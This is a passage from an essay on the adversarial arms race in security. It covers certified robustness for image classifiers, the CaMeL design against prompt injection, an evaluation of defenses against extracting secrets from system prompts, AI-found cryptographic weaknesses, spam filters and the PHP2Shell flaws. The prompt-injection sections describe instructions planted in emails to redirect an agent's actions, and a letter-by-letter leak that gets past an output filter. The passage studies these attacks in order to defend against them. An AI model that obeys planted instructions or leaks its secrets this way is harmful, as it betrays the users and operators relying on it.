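R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) about −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A color picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.64/√3072 ≈ 0.012, or about 3 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker could instead change a single value by about 163 levels.

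RobustBench lets attackers change every value by up to 8 levels at once, a distance of up to 1.74. Certifying that full distance with the same noise would require all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies to get the same answer. More noise increases R if the probabilities stay the same, but they usually get worse because the noise also hides detail that the network needs.

The proof also depends on p_A and p_B, which the system can only estimate. To estimate them, Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong.

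Researchers measure these defenses by certified accuracy, the share of pictures that a system classifies correctly with proof that no change within the bound will alter the result. Cohen and colleagues reached 49 percent on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5. In 2023 a team including Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many other defenses, raised this to 71 percent by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. But an ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 values, so a distance of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by only a third of one brightness level.

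Certified accuracy is much lower when an attacker can change every value by up to 8 levels. For this bound, RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with a proof, a small network from 2020 that gets 44.7 percent of unaltered pictures right. The proof guarantees 32.2 percent under attack, and the strongest attacks leave 32.6 percent, so a better attack could lower its accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The leading model gets 73.7 percent under the attacks tried so far, more than twice as much, but nobody has proved that a better attack won't lower that figure. Certified training still tends to use small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used one with seven layers, whereas the leading model has 94.

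### Attackers who ignore the bound

Even a perfect certificate covers only changes within the stated bound, and most real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Justin Gilmer and colleagues made this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker must keep changes too small to notice, and found few convincing ones. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers only need to keep the sales pitch readable, and in 2005 they moved it into images.

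An attacker who can choose any input can also try ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because the robust model makes more mistakes on them.

Robustness doesn't carry over well even between norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a change. Athalye and colleagues noted that a model trained against changes capped at each pixel gets only limited protection against other kinds. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten robust models.

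The usual reply is that resisting small changes is a minimum standard. Attackers who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes isn't safe in any realistic setting. That's a good reason to keep testing against small changes, but it doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues' question of whether a system that passes the test is any safer in use.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

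It's hard even to define a useful bound for prompt injection, because a planted instruction can be any text. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues therefore presented CaMeL, a system that assumes the model may be fooled and puts the guarantee outside it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in the landlord's latest email. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the email and decides what to do next, so text planted in the email can make it do something else. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. The other reads the email and fills in those two values, but it can't take actions. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a set of rules.

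This defence does not depend on a model detecting the attack. If the email contains the words "forward all messages to this address", nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards messages. The attacker can still plant a false account number, but the system records that the number came from an email, so a rule can stop the payment or require the user to confirm it.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Some tasks don't suit the design. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the first model can't write the program, because it never sees the email.

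The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the rules, which somebody has to write and maintain. If users have to confirm actions too often, they learn to click "yes" without reading. CaMeL also can't stop an email from causing a false summary when the user asked only for a summary. Still, a false summary usually does less harm than a false payment, and losing seven points of usefulness seems reasonable for an assistant that handles money.

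The output filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* is a simpler kind of outside control. It blocks any reply containing text from the model's instructions, where the testers had planted three secrets. Of the nine configurations they tried in April 2026, only the two with this filter withstood the attacks. The other single defenses failed after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks. A combination of all the defenses except the filter leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but only minor fragments.

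The filter's record of no leaks in 15,000 attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. The test counted a leak only if a reply contained text from the instructions, which is exactly what the filter blocks. If a reply spelled out a password one letter at a time, the filter would miss it and the test wouldn't count it as a leak. The total is also unclear, since six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. Swept AI, which ran the test, sells this kind of testing.

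The result supports the idea that a fixed rule applies whatever argument someone makes, but the rule has to cover the right thing. For secrets, the paper also recommends the safer option of keeping them out of the model's instructions altogether, since a model can't reveal a password it has never seen.

### Cryptography as the example of lasting security

People who say security can last usually have cryptography in mind. Its designers assume that the attacker knows everything about the method except the key, much as in a white-box attack. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every key but adds very little work for the defender. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

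This calculation assumes that the attacker has no shortcut. Much of the internet's cryptography depends on mathematical problems that seem to have none, but nobody has proved this. Cryptographers trust these problems mainly because capable people have tried to solve them for decades and failed. The same kind of evidence supports adversarial training, but there is far less of it.

AI models began to contribute to cryptanalysis in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. It also describes a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone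 can check the HAWK attack by running it on a weaker version of the scheme, where it recovers keys within hours. Checking the AES result takes more expert work.

Green thought the timing was good. The internet is already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers, so weaknesses found now can influence the choice of replacements. Green wrote that in the best case "we gain real confidence in the problems we've identified" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

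In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and a software patch can't remove them. They don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

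The statement says the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", but it doesn't say which algorithms are weak, how much computing an attack would take or when that might become affordable. It also doesn't say whether anyone else has found the same weaknesses, though it warns that American labs aren't the only ones doing such research. The two companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't work out from the statement how much time is left.

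According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" on December 2. In a joint statement the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. These assessments can both be true, because an attack may be impractical today and still matter a great deal for messages that have to stay secret for years. An adversary can record those messages now and decrypt them later.

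Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They can because cryptographers had standardized replacements before anyone announced these weaknesses. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded from the episode that readiness depends on being able to switch algorithms quickly rather than on trusting any one of them. Image classifiers have no comparable replacement ready, since the models ranked just below the leader on RobustBench were trained in much the same way.

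## What the dispute turns on: limits in principle, pace and cost

Cryptography has lasted for decades, but two well-known mathematical results seem to rule out robust defense against viruses or altered pictures.

### Limits in principle

In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without error. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector D always labels programs correctly. An attacker can write a program that runs D on itself, then infects nothing if D labels it a virus and infects other programs if D doesn't, so D is wrong either way.

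The proof rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector that may raise false alarms can catch every virus. For example, a computer that runs only programs from a carefully checked list will never run an unlisted virus, though it will also block harmless programs that nobody has checked yet. Cohen saw that a system that blocks whatever it can't clear becomes less and less useful for sharing, and he considered only isolation provably safe.

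Cohen also pointed out that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that can get around it. His example virus put the line 1234567 at the start of each infected file. A scanner could look for that line, and the virus writer could then change it to 123456. The race could continue endlessly, but the proof doesn't determine how much work each step takes. Generic decryption let analysts undo weeks of a virus writer's work in minutes or hours, which is consistent with Cohen's argument.

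Ali Shafahi and colleagues took up the same question for image classifiers in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2019). Their proof relies on the fact that if a region covers at least half the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every other point on the sphere is close to it. The proof treats each picture as a point on the sphere, which a classifier divides into regions, one per class. At most one class can cover more than half the sphere. For any other class, the points outside it cover at least half, so almost every point in the class is close to a point with a different label.

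Real pictures aren't spread evenly over the sphere, so the proof needs a number V, which compares the density of a class where its pictures are most crowded with the density of an even spread. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the share of the class that the classifier gets right and that no change of size ε can spoil is at most about

0.63 · V · e^(−nε²/2)

For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072. If ε is 0.1 and V is 1,000, at most 0.013 percent of the pictures are safe. If V is 10 million, the formula gives 130 percent, which is no limit. Nobody knows how to calculate V for real pictures, but it is probably enormous, because nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like static and the recognizable pictures occupy a tiny part of the space.

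The proof also assumes that the classifier must label every input. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can escape the limit, although an attacker can then push good pictures into the "don't know" region. In experiments, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits until they had about as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures. The CIFAR-10 pictures were still easier to attack, so the complexity of the pictures seems to matter more than the number of pixels. They ended by calling their question "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the size of the change and how one measures it.

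Both results are good arguments against promises of perfect defense in general, but they don't show that adequate defense is impossible in a particular case. The certified defenses described earlier are consistent with both results, because each certificate covers one picture and one stated bound. People recognize pictures reliably despite small changes, which suggests that today's classifiers are well short of any real limit.

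### General strength or cycles

A race with no fixed limit could still cycle through the same strategies. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this with Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, which run in one shared memory of about 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to make the others crash, for instance by scattering instructions that kill any program that runs them. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code and its own.

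A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. Each round searched for a new warrior, w_t, that did best against all the earlier winners:

w_t = the w with the highest average score against {w₀, w₁, …, w_(t−1)}

The score rewards both surviving and eliminating rivals. In a battle between two warriors, the game awards two points at a steady rate and splits them among the warriors still running. If one crashes halfway through, it gets half a point and the survivor gets one and a half. The search also kept warriors with different styles of play, even weak ones, because a weak program can be a step toward a strong one.

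Training against a single opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran one round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3 percent of these warriors, but each program alone beat or tied only 27.9 percent on average. With more rounds, the average program steadily improved against 317 human-written warriors it had not trained on, and one of the best programs beat 80 percent of them.

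The warriors' behavior also became more alike across 96 separate runs, though their code did not. Within each run, behavior changed less as the rounds went on. Some of this slowing comes from the design, because the newest opponent is one of two in the second round but only one of ten in the tenth. The process hadn't settled, and the trend implied that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

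Kumar and colleagues found that training warriors against up to ten previous winners, instead of only the latest one, reduced cycles by 77 percent. In a cycle, warrior a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, as in rock-paper-scissors. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, which covers simulated contests between attackers and defenders. A program can lose its ability to beat an old opponent while it adapts to a new one, and a common remedy is to keep an archive of old opponents. The malware detectors that improved over repeated rounds of retraining had such an archive, because they trained on every earlier successful disguise.

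So racing can build general strength if the competitors remember old opponents, but the evidence is weaker for security than for Core War. The human-written warriors never adapted to the new ones, so the experiment tested unfamiliar opponents, not adaptive attacks. Core War's rules also stayed fixed, whereas spammers could move their sales pitch into a picture. Researchers are now evolving attacks and defenses together for AI systems too. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods in which new jailbreaks guide updates to a model's safeguards, and the updates change which jailbreaks work next.

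### How fast attackers adapt

Researchers have also tried to measure how fast attackers adapt outside the laboratory. In *Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen's Race* (2018), Harang and Ducau of the security company Sophos used malware detectors to track how malware changed as attackers ended old campaigns, started new ones and modified others. Some of their measures were simple distances, and others used Fisher information, which measures how much a dataset can reveal about the right settings for a model. This method can't isolate the effect of detection, because a model can only detect changes in the features it uses, and criminals also end campaigns for other reasons.

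Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six releases of the free filter SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. SpamAssassin scores messages with hundreds of rules, each of which targets a particular trick. In five of the six releases, the new rules matched fewer messages after the release date. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007.

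That drop looks like a quick response by spammers, and Calais Guerra and colleagues read it that way. Some of it could be ordinary turnover, since developers wrote the rules to fit spam they had already seen. Individual tricks followed different trends. Fake message identifiers that imitated Microsoft Outlook fell from 23 percent of spam to 1 percent after SpamAssassin began to detect them, while illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1 percent to 5 percent.

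About a fifth of the spam at the end of the period was still of an old, "classical" kind that every filter release detected well. In 2010, the 2007 release became the best filter for a growing share of spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspected that spammers had gone back to a trick from 2006 because the newest release no longer caught it well, which would be an example of cycling. They suggested combining old and new filters.

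Justin Mason, who created SpamAssassin, tracked one of the filter's rules in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005). The rule looked for an unusual format in the marker that separates the parts of an email, and it matched 17 percent of the spam in a large collection and no legitimate mail. It entered the project's public code in May 2004, where anyone could read it, but stayed about as effective for the next four months. Its effectiveness declined slowly after the official release in September, and it still caught a good share of spam in May 2005. Mason guessed that many spammers used pirated software that they couldn't update, or cared more about getting past the filters of large providers such as AOL.

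Denial-of-service attacks flood a website with traffic until it can't serve its users. O'Reilly and colleagues describe attackers and defenders in this field who keep changing tactics while the number of attacks barely changes. Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, shrank sharply when defenders repelled an attack, then adapted and grew again. The steady number of attacks is consistent with a Red Queen race, but also with a steady supply of attackers with steady budgets.

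These field studies seem to conflict with the research in which adaptive attacks broke nearly every defense because the two measure different attackers. A research team works on one defense until it breaks, while a spammer with old software moves on to an easier mailbox. A published defense may stay useful for a year or more to a company that mostly faces attackers like the spammer, but it does not protect a target that someone particularly wants to reach.

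### A bearable balance

Some practitioners think it is a mistake to ask who is winning. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, argues in *The Eternal Cycle of Cybersecurity* that defenders should aim for equilibrium, not victory. Attackers adapt when defenses improve. When companies got better at restoring files from backups, for example, ransomware gangs began to steal data and threaten to publish it. In Zeltser's view, a company that blocks every attack is spending too much on defense.

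Suppose a company faces 100 attacks a year and can choose among four levels of defense. The table shows its total yearly cost, defense plus losses, if each successful attack costs $10,000 or $1 million.

| Spending on defense | Successful attacks | Total cost at $10,000 each | Total cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $1,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 10 | $200,000 | $10,100,000 |
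| $300,000 | 1 | $310,000 | $1,300,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Letting ten attacks through is cheapest when losses are small, as Zeltser would expect, but blocking every attack is cheapest when losses are large. The equilibrium view therefore suits spam and card fraud much better than a power grid, where one successful attack may be intolerable.

A balance that the defender can bear may still be bad for the people it is supposed to protect, if they bear most of the damage. Suppose each successful attack does $1 million of damage, of which the company bears 1 percent and its customers the rest. The company's costs are then those in the $10,000 column, where its cheapest option is to spend $100,000. With that choice, the company and its customers together lose $10.1 million.

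### Whether AI changes the pace

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, provided an early example of the race with AI on both sides. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, said it independently found both some weeks later, using OpenAI and Google models.

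The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had already found one of the flaws in 2024. According to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, the work stalled because its developers couldn't agree on a fix. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, adds that the bugs found that year didn't seem exploitable. It is easy to postpone fixing a flaw that nobody knows how to exploit, but AI has since made exploitation possible.

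How much the AI contributed is less certain. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports Wiz's claim that one researcher did in a week what would have taken an excellent team months. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. According to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), Chainguard, which supplies secured software, said it found the same problem in one night with a basic prompt. But one of the original researchers had told Chainguard that day that something was coming in PHP, which makes the discovery less impressive. It also raises a worry about secrecy, because a small hint may now be enough to find a flaw.

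The repair took much longer than a night. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains the first flaw. When a request used too much memory, PHP abandoned whatever it was doing and began to clean up, sometimes working through half-built data. An attacker could choose when memory ran out and so control what the cleanup found. The new version finishes the current step before it stops, and it shuts down the whole process if memory use goes far over the limit. This removed the dangerous jump to cleanup, not just one way of exploiting it, but developers had to change 390 files.

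The security team opened its report on the flaw on August 27 and released the fix on October 21, 55 days later. Nearly 100 suppliers were preparing updates in secret. On October 20, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News. The post was taken down, but screenshots had already reached other sites. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. A forum user later said they had broken the secrecy by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, but Chainguard published fixed versions more than six hours before that release.

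Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by pointing to reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, and Whittaker cites a report from Amazon of some exploitation before the release. Whittaker infers that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

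The mass break-ins that many people expected hadn't come by October 30. Whittaker credits the secrecy, which mostly held, and the difficulty of exploiting these particular bugs. But millions of websites and servers still lacked the fix. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The early lack of mass break-ins can't answer that question, because the emergency response may have prevented them.

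AI can speed up the search for flaws, by both attackers and defenders, more than it speeds up repairs. Suppose defenders need eight weeks to prepare a fix and four more to install it. An attacker who starts at the same time and needs 26 weeks to build an exploit will finish after the fix is installed, but one who needs only a week will have 11 weeks to use it. Defenders can offset this by searching first, as Calif did, and by fixing old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. OpenAI calls such a head start a "Defender's Window" and has promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its security program. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that account, but in Calif's case researchers reported the flaws before any known mass attack.

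Finding flaws faster also means more work for the people who fix them. Lorenc said that Chainguard had been handling hundreds of such reports a day for three months. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation told Reuters that bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same. Whittaker adds that big technology companies don't pay for their share of use. As in the invented company's case, the people who decide how much to spend on defense bear only a small part of the losses. The Foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security.
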